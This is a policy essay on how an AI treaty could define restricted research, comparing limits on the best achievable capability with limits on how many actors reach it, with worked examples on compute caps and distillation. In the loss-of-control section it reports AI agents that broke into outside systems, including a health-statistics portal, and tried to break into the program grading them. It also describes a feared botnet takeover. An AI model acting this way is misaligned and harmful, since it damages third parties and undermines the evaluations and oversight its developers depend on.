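# Defining restricted AI research: limiting the best achievable capability or limiting how many actors reach it

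## Why a treaty would restrict research, and what the definition must decide

Several groups have proposed international treaties that would limit how powerful AI systems may become. These proposals commonly include a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Some also restrict research, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A treaty that restricts research must define which research it covers. It could cover work that raises the best capability anyone in the world can achieve, or work that lets more companies, states or individuals reach a capability that somebody already has. The choice affects which techniques are restricted. Distillation, a very common one, looks harmless if the aim is to limit the best capability, but is a central concern if the aim is to limit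 how many actors reach it.

No treaty restricting AI research is in force as of December 2026, and the texts that experts discuss are proposals. A detailed one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. It aims to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the United Nations. In the same month, Koh and Walton (2026) argued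 for urgent international legal work on AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, and Miotti (2026) called for superintelligence to be prohibited outright in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

### What sets a model's capability

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model handles its training examples well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer needs extensive data, specialised staff and large computing resources, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training computation is the number of operations this adjustment takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators can see it more easily than the other requirements because a large training run needs thousands of expensive,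 specialised chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Capability also depends on the design of the model, the training procedure and the quality of the data. Researchers sum up these influences as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, treats efficiency as a multiplier:

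effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method needs 10^23 operations for what used to take 10^24, the gain is 10. A developer who still uses 10^24 operations then gets a model that would have needed 10^25 under the old method.

A compute cap limits the training compute in this product but not the efficiency gain. If efficiency rises threefold a year, the historical rate on which Scher and colleagues rely, then after three years a run just below the cap would be equivalent to a run with 27 times as much compute at the start. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and below 10^22 the draft requires neither approval nor monitoring. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the same drop would take two years.

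A treaty could lower the cap every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that the cap would have to come down, but sees a limit to this approach. As the computation needed for a given capability shrinks, so does the cluster of chips that inspectors have to find, and eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years of ordinary progress, and another jump of that size could come with little warning. They call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend it here because capability would otherwise keep rising through better methods. Barnett co-wrote their draft and builds on it, so his paper does not independently confirm their argument.

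How fast a cap would lose its force is far less certain than why it would. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, which compounds over three years to between 8-fold and 125,000-fold. The sixtyfold figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, and the best models may improve at a different rate.

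Recent evidence shows no sign of a slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict company code they were not trained on. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures track models by release date, so they don't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

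A research restriction also has to cover the source of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. A clause that named only "algorithms" would have missed the larger part, at least at the small scale they tested. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a new balance between model size and quantity of data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the training run. If that pattern is general, a cap would stay somewhat more effective than the yearly averages suggest, because developers beneath it could not get gains that appear only in larger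 runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23, an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls heroic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements in capability have increasingly come from post-training, which is further training after the first large run, and from extra computation at the time of use. A cap on total training computation counts post-training but not computation at the time of use.

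### The frontier and the number of actors who reach a level

Write c_i for the highest capability that actor i can achieve at a given time, where an actor may be a company, a state, a university or a single person. The frontier is the largest of these values:

F = max c_i

Diffusion is growth in N(L), the number of actors for whom c_i is at least some fixed level L.

The best achievable capability can change while the number of actors who reach a given level stays the same, and vice versa. Suppose five developers have scores on a capability scale, and the drafters worry about level 60, at which a model becomes useful for, say, breaking into computer networks.

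| | A | B | C | D | E | Frontier F | N(60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 2 |
| A improves alone | 120 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 | 2 |
| C, D and E catch up | 90 | 70 | 65 | 62 | 60 | 90 | 5 |

If only A improves, the world's best model becomes more capable, but the number of developers above the worrying level stays at two. If C, D and E catch up instead, that number rises to five, although the best model is no more capable than before.

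This separation has a limit. A's move from 90 to 120 does not change N(60), but it raises N(100) from zero to one. Whoever advances the frontier is the first to reach some higher level, so the two quantities can change independently only for levels that somebody has already reached. The effect of a diffusion definition, which restricts research because it would let more actors reach a stated level, therefore depends heavily on where that level is set.

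In real cases, both quantities usually change. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Falling costs let more people reach a given level of capability, and they also let the richest developers get more capability for the same money.

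"Reach" also needs a precise definition. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. If possessing a model counts as reaching its level, N(L) can jump within months of the first actor reaching L. N(L) grows more slowly if only the ability to train such a model counts.

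### Distillation as the test case

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. For example, a company with a large model that is expensive to run can collect its answers to many questions and train a small, cheap model on them to handle everyday requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the practice as routine among leading developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in direct comparisons people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to its smaller relative, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time, though OpenAI's small models do clearly worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual recall.

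Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's answers, can spread capability to more actors without raising the best achievable capability. The student normally ends up at or a little below its teacher's level, so a frontier definition (one that restricts research because it would raise the frontier) seems not to cover the technique. But a rival with a tenth of the computing power can train on the same teacher's answers, and Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that this narrows a tenfold gap in computation severalfold without closing it. A diffusion definition is meant to prevent this kind of spread. The same essay says that distillation mainly helps such a rival catch up, and that only new methods and better data give it a chance to overtake the frontier. However, it adds that a developer who has caught up will find overtaking easier later on.

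### The nuclear comparison

Arms control has long made a similar distinction. In vertical proliferation, actors that already have weapons build more or better ones, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In horizontal proliferation, weapons spread to more actors, as when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. A rising frontier resembles the "better weapons" part of vertical proliferation, and diffusion resembles horizontal proliferation.

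The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 mainly limits horizontal proliferation. Five states kept their weapons, the other members agreed not to acquire any, and the treaty commits its members only to negotiate on disarmament. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement names Article I of that treaty as the model for the draft's Article I. This model is a little odd, because the draft forbids the leading powers to advance towards superintelligence as firmly as it forbids everyone else.

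The comparison is weakest on copying. A state that knows how a bomb works must still produce uranium or plutonium for each one. With AI, almost all the cost is in making the first copy. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but a cluster of only a few can run it, and the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Stealing or publishing the weights can therefore raise N(L) from one to thousands without any research.

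The spread of AI is also harder to reverse than the spread of nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and international inspectors checked the result. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and Barnett doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a secret model. Even a well-worded restriction on research therefore covers only some of the ways capability spreads. A treaty that let a few developers advance the frontier while holding everyone else back would also depend on those developers keeping their weights secure.

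### The choices a drafter faces

A drafter who accepts the case for restricting research must first decide whether the treaty guards mainly against harms that a single developer could cause or against harms that grow with the number of developers. Applying that aim requires a test of whether a given line of research would raise the frontier, widen access or do both. The drafter must then word the clause, and existing drafts offer language to borrow or avoid. The drafter can test that wording on distillation, first under a frontier definition and then under a diffusion definition, to see what each permits and forbids. Finally, the drafter must decide whether to combine the two definitions and who rules on research that neither clearly covers.

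## Choosing the aim: harms that need one developer and harms that grow with many

A drafter can choose between the two aims by asking how each feared harm depends on N(L), the number of actors above a dangerous level L. If every such actor has the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N(L)

Suppose a developer who builds a superintelligent system has a 10% chance of losing control of it. With five such developers, the risk that at least one loses control is 41%. Cutting the number to one lowers the risk to 10%, but only a limit on the frontier, which keeps the number at zero, removes it. Now suppose each holder of a model that can help design a biological weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for that. The risk is 0.005% with five holders and 63% with 100,000, so a limit on diffusion that kept the number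 small would remove nearly all of that risk.

These figures are made up, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Two corrections would sharpen the contrast between the two kinds of harm. Developers who use the same training methods may fail in the same way, so a second developer adds less to the risk of losing control than the formula implies. Malicious people are also likely to be rarer among a few large companies than among the general public, so the average risk per holder rises as access widens.

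### Loss of control

MIRI makes the most direct argument for limiting the frontier. Scher and colleagues hold that superintelligence would threaten everyone, no matter who built it or where. Because a model's behaviour comes out of automated training, even a careful developer cannot give it a particular goal by hand or be certain how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

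A halt has to cover every country. By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Some recent incidents show a single developer losing control of its systems on a small scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one into a non-public portal for Australian health statistics, and reports that the company has notified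 more than 100 organisations. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incidents are good evidence that one company's mistake can affect outsiders, but weaker evidence for MIRI's larger claim that a superintelligent system would escape control for good.

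Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development, whereas MIRI wants to halt it. His September plan has three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced systems go wrong. He believes researchers can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

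*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable. It proposes five elements for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but doubts it is enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, models it as delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and he believes making the risk very small would take many years.

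The disagreement over how much time safety research needs affects what a frontier definition is for. A halt would make research within the definition illegal, while Amodei's approach would allow much of it, but later or with evaluators watching.

### Biological and cyber misuse

A terrorist group needs only a model good enough for its purpose, not the best one, so a drafter who worries about such groups has to watch a fixed level of capability. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a nonproliferation strategy against this danger, which consists of tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models. They aim it at malicious groups and deal with competition between great powers separately, through deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

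In her reply to them, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society is not ready. She rejects the conclusion that only strict control of access can help, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore target the frontier by concentrating on a few enormous computing clusters, but to target a fixed level it has to watch more and more people as the necessary equipment shrinks. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

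Toner would use the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. In that time, governments and companies could train the operators of power grids and hospitals, build the newest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She is not a specialist in either field and offers these measures as a sketch. She supports modest limits on access where they lengthen the buffer, such as a lag of months or years before developers openly release the equivalent of a new private model.

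The effect of a research restriction on this buffer can be estimated roughly. If a capability costs C₀ to train at first and becomes dangerous once it costs only C₁, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the delay in years is

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln g

When the cost of training a model must fall from $100 million to $100,000, the delay is 6.3 years if efficiency triples each year and 3 years if it rises tenfold. A restriction that slowed annual efficiency growth from tenfold to twofold would extend the delay to about 10 years. The formula does not account for cheaper chips, and it applies only to people who train their own model. People who can download one wait only a few months, which is how long open-weight developers now take to catch up. A diffusion definition would lengthen that wait only if it applied to developers of open-weight models.

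Other critics of nonproliferation add that it takes a lot of resources and gets harder as AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that containing nuclear weapons took an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although every weapon's dependence on enriched uranium made enforcement easier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that controlling how systems spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. It recommends work that reduces the harm from a given level of diffusion. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against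 AI risks. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects more than capability does, and they do not assume that automated AI research will end in superintelligence. If they are right, the case for restricting research is weaker under either aim.

Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation is enough. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have time to act first. Toner concedes much of this and expects her strategy to struggle if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore does not apply to a frontier definition aimed at loss of control.

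If a restriction can only delay the spread of a capability, that counts against making a diffusion definition permanent. The restriction's value then depends on what defenders do with the time, and a drafter could reasonably attach an expiry date or a programme of defensive work. A frontier definition cannot replace a diffusion definition where somebody already has the dangerous capability. Toner quotes an OpenAI assessment from early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A ban in 2027 on raising the frontier would probably come too late to prevent that level of capability, though it could keep anyone from reaching more dangerous levels.

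### Rivalry between states

Competition between the United States and China does not clearly favor either aim. If only one state passes a militarily decisive level of capability, the others fear domination. If two or more pass it, they may race each other or go to war. Both dangers disappear only when no state has passed it, which requires a limit on the frontier that every capable state accepts and can verify.

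Amodei assumes in his proposals that such an agreement may not come. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Alex Shultz, 2026) quotes his condition, in the September essay, that any slowdown be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. With a six-month lead, American developers could slow down by at most six months in total. To lengthen the lead, Amodei asks for better security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants to end sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. In the November essay, he keeps the export controls and, according to *On Dario’s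 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills before Congress.

Amodei thus wants to limit both the frontier and diffusion, but for different actors. American companies would advance more slowly, and Chinese companies would find it harder to catch up, which is supposed to make the American slowdown feasible.

Lifland objects that the American lead is far too short for the years of safety work he thinks necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Parrack is more optimistic that the United States could slow down for a while and then recover, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, while its lead in research is only a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing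 power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. However, the conversion from computing power to research speed is rough, and the advantage shrinks if export controls fail.

A longer lead could also be dangerous. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei never explains how a better model turns into military domination, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained forces. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. If so, holding China back could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent.

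### Whether curbs on spread speed up the frontier

A diffusion definition may work against a limit on the frontier by protecting the leader's income. A developer pays for an expensive model expecting to sell access at a good price until rivals match it. If rivals can match it within months by training on its answers, or if customers can download something equivalent, the price falls and the next model is harder to finance. A treaty that made imitation slower would extend the period of high prices, much as a patent does. Under a compute cap, the leader could not spend the extra money on larger training runs but could spend it on better methods, and a diffusion definition might allow that research as long as the company kept the results to itself.

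Recent experience suggests that fast imitation has not stopped investors from paying for the next model. Open-weight models have followed a few months behind the leaders throughout 2026, yet progress at the frontier accelerated. Dave Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. We don't know how much more investors would pay if imitation were slower.

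Competition can also push in the other direction, by giving a company with a rival close behind a reason to hurry. Amodei relies on this when he argues that a longer lead over China would allow a slower pace. But a longer lead doesn't oblige a company to slow down, and a treaty that limits only diffusion leaves that decision to the leading company.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposes the reverse policy. Writing on the day of Amodei's September essay, he asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt. Gold argues that leading companies will shape every other kind of regulation, because nobody else understands the details well enough to write it, and that the resulting rules will protect them from smaller competitors. He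 describes the law as a real sacrifice for Anthropic and claims that it would slow progress at the frontier. He implies that lost profit would cause the slowdown but doesn't explain how.

The mechanism is plausible, though limited. Once the weights were public, any company with enough chips could sell access to the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and the original developer would struggle to recover what it had spent on training. The law would also be easy to enforce, since anyone can check whether a public model's weights are available, while compliance with a ban on research is much harder to check.

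The exemption for internal models is the main weakness. A company could keep its best model private, use it to speed up its own research and publish only weaker ones, so the frontier could keep rising out of public view. The exemption would also allow the process that worries Amodei most, in which AI systems help build their successors. State-funded projects and companies with patient investors would depend less on sales. Every rival would also receive a free copy of each released model to improve, which might bring more researchers close to the frontier and so help advance it.

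Gold's law might still slow companies that need revenue from each model to pay for the next. It would much more certainly put every publicly offered capability within reach of anyone who could run the model, immediately and permanently, which is the opposite of what a drafter worried about biological or cyber misuse wants. Neither Gold's claim nor the claim that limiting the spread of capabilities funds faster progress at the frontier is based on measurement. A drafter who wants to limit the frontier would do better to restrict it directly than to rely on either.

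### Why a limit on the frontier still depends on spread

A halt at the frontier fails if many actors can approach it unseen. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed for the same capability falls from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the number is less than one after two years. Inspectors would then have to watch consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

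This calculation assumes that the person trying to evade the treaty knows the better methods. A technique that stays inside one closely monitored company doesn't help anyone else hide, while a published technique helps everyone. Methods that need much less computation than today's deep learning would be worse still, because the treaty's chip monitoring depends on dangerous projects being large.

The number of potential violators matters too. Suppose that intelligence agencies have a 95% chance of detecting any one secret project. A single project then has a 5% chance of escaping detection. With 20 projects, each detected independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 64%. So even a treaty that aims only to limit the best achievable capability has a reason to limit how many actors could attempt a secret project.

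This reason is narrower than the one based on misuse. A small company that trains a customer-service model on a larger model's answers increases access to AI, but may come no closer to building superintelligence. A frontier treaty needs to limit the spread of whatever would let an actor train a system near or above the current frontier without detection. A treaty against misuse has to set L at the point where a model becomes useful to an attacker, which may be far lower, and it has to count people who have such a model but didn't train it.

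Limiting the best achievable capability can also reduce misuse, because every new capability appears first at the frontier and, if Toner is right, becomes cheap within a few years. Someone who fears misuse and has given up on controlling access could therefore support a halt to keep the next dangerous level from appearing. Scher and colleagues mention reduced misuse as one of a halt's further benefits. But under a halt without any limit on diffusion, attackers would eventually have systems as capable as the defenders', and defenders would lose the advantage of holding the best models. Some people argue that a newer model can protect against attacks by older ones, and Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases.

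Slowing the frontier can also help to limit diffusion, because it would give leading companies time to improve their security. They are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Parrack argues that an American lead is largely an illusion if China can close most of the gap overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying their secret methods.

### The objection that limits on spread concentrate power

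A restriction on diffusion lets the actors who are already ahead keep what it denies to others. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is asking to slow. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) collects similar complaints. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accuses Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks he wants to protect the company from cheaper Chinese models. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and took most of its material from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so its selection of critics is hardly neutral. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay evidence that America is pursuing "technological hegemony". Anthropic has been open about wanting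 to stay ahead, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up.

A commercial motive does not make the safety argument wrong. An engineered virus would be just as dangerous if the rule that prevented it also increased Anthropic's profits. But the motive is a good reason to be suspicious of a definition that the leading companies helped write, and to ask who decides what it covers.

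Scher and colleagues reply to a related charge, that their agreement would enable authoritarian rule. They admit that tracking researchers and centralising AI infrastructure create opportunities for abuse, but argue that the present course is worse. Without a halt, they say, a private company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest shared control between states, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

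This reply is a good defense of a frontier definition, which stops the leaders along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up America's technological lead. The reply is much weaker as a defense of a diffusion definition, which lets the leaders continue and could increase their advantage. Even the MIRI plan does not treat states equally, since the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement.

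A defender of a diffusion definition needs other arguments. Misuse would harm weak states as well as strong ones, and a treaty could let people everywhere use AI services without giving them the weights or the methods to build their own. The restriction could also be temporary, as Toner's account of the buffer suggests. These terms would make the arrangement more acceptable to those who are behind but would still leave them behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, a treaty that includes China and limits diffusion will probably have to limit the leaders too.

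## Testing whether a line of research raises the frontier or widens access

Whichever aim the drafters choose, they need a way to tell which research works against it. They can estimate how much computation a new method saves at the largest budget anyone can use, where a saving raises the frontier, and at the level of capability that worries them, where a saving lets more actors reach that level.

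### The access effect and the performance effect

The model behind this test comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which Pilz and colleagues published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts it into operations at a rate that depends on the hardware, and f_a converts the operations into performance p at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency. Both conversions improve over time.

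On a graph of performance against investment, an improvement shifts the curve left and up. The leftward shift is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The upward shift is the performance effect, in which a given investment buys more performance. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By then, anyone with $4.6 million to spend could presumably train a model better than GPT-3.

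Because the same improvement can both raise the frontier and widen access, Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities to spread while the leaders stay ahead. The richest developers apply each improvement to the largest budget and so reach new capabilities first. But one effect can occur without the other. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a cheaper method for that task helps only people who are behind. Leaders can also raise the frontier without widening access by keeping their best methods secret or increasing their spending faster than everyone else.

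Performance in this model means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Capabilities, such as solving programming problems, may appear abruptly as performance improves. A drafter can therefore estimate how much computation a method saves more confidently than they can predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

### A worked example

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the start, and let C_i be the number of operations actor i can spend on a training run. R_L is the number of operations that level L required at the start. Then:

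F depends on A × max C_i

N(L) = the number of actors for whom A × C_i ≥ R_L

Suppose 5 actors can use 10^26 FLOP, the most anyone can use. Including those 5, 50 actors can use at least 10^25 and 500 can use at least 10^24. The same pattern holds throughout this range, so a tenfold cut in the compute required to reach a capability level multiplies the number of actors who can reach it by ten. The drafters worry about a level that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach.

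| | Frontier, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Actors at the worrying level |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 50 |
| Threefold gain at every scale | 3 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Tenfold saving, but only up to the level of the best existing model | 10^26 | 500 |
| Fourfold gain at the largest budget, none at 10^25 or below | 4 × 10^26 | 50 |

A general threefold gain raises the frontier and triples the number of actors at the worrying level, though the exact tripling depends on how budgets are distributed. If nobody had a budget between 10^24 and 10^25, the same gain would add no actors at that level, so the drafters need to know how much computing power each actor has as well as how good the method is.

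The tenfold saving applies only to capabilities that somebody already has. Distillation works like this as long as the student cannot pass its teacher.

The fourfold gain benefits only the developers with the largest budgets. In practice, such a gain would probably grow with the size of the run instead of appearing suddenly. If it rose smoothly from nothing at 10^25 to fourfold in the largest runs, matching today's best model would also become cheaper, and about 12 actors could do it instead of five. So even research that helps only large runs slightly widens access to capabilities just below the frontier.

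The saving in the last two rows changes with scale, so a single number A can't describe it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) operations to match what the old one did with C. The drafters' test is then to estimate f at the top of the range and at R_L.

### Why a compute cap brings the definitions together

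Without a cap, a developer can raise the frontier by buying more chips. Better methods may encourage this, because a larger run is a better investment when each operation yields more performance. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were becoming more efficient.

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, only A can still rise. Efficiency gains, including those from better data and post-training, become the main way to raise the frontier, though using more computation when running a model still helps.

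The cap also makes budgets more equal. In the example, 500 actors can spend 10^24 FLOP, and under the cap none may spend more. If somebody publishes a method that triples efficiency, all 500 can train a model that none of them could legally have trained before, and about 1,000 more actors can train what those 500 could train previously. A frontier definition and a diffusion definition would therefore both restrict the research behind that method.

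If the pattern of budgets continued down to 10^22 FLOP, 50,000 actors could do what now takes 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years of threefold annual efficiency gains.

The overlap is incomplete in the early years of a treaty, because existing models may have used far more computation than the cap allows. If companies keep those models, the frontier in the example starts at 10^26, and developers under the cap need a hundredfold gain to match it. At threefold progress a year, that takes 4.2 years, during which better training methods would let more actors reach existing levels without raising the best achievable capability. A frontier definition read literally would not restrict that research. Leaving it unrestricted would be risky, since every gain brings capped developers closer to raising the frontier. Companies could also use many of the same methods to train their old models further.

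Cheaper chips also affect the two aims differently. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If a cap limits the number of operations in a training run, cheaper chips don't let anyone legally exceed it, but they let more actors afford a run just below it.

### The four possible results

Most research can be placed by asking whether it saves computation at the largest budget and at the worrying level.

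| | Saves computation at the worrying level | Saves nothing there |
|---|---|---|
| **Saves computation at the largest budget** | Raises both: a published method that works at every scale | Frontier only: a method that works only in very large runs, or one that a leading developer keeps secret |
| **Saves nothing there** | Access only: a cheaper way to reproduce what an existing model can do, such as distillation | Neither: a change that makes no measurable difference to the cost of training |

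An example of research that neither raises the frontier nor widens access is the comparison of common learning-rate schedules, which set how strongly a training run adjusts the weights at each stage. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching between them made a negligible difference to the computation needed.

Research can move between cells even if the technique stays the same. A secret method belongs in the frontier-only cell while only one leading developer has it, and moves to "both" when that developer publishes it or an employee takes it to a competitor. The formulas would need a separate efficiency A_i for each actor to include this.

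The classification also depends on which capability level the drafters worry about. In the worked example, the gain confined to large runs is frontier-only if they worry about a level that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach. If they worry about the level of today's best model, the same gain increases the number of actors who can reach it from five to 12 and belongs under "both".

### Gains that appear only at large scale

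Much of the past decade's algorithmic progress may belong in or near the frontier-only cell. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt performance until training runs become large. It measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the computation the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the computation the new method needs.

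Sanderson and colleagues estimated some gains from published work. In the paper that introduced the transformer, the best earlier English-to-French translation system had taken 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, while the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20-fold. A larger version gave a gain of about 50-fold. They estimated a gain of about 7-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. They classify both transformers and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent.

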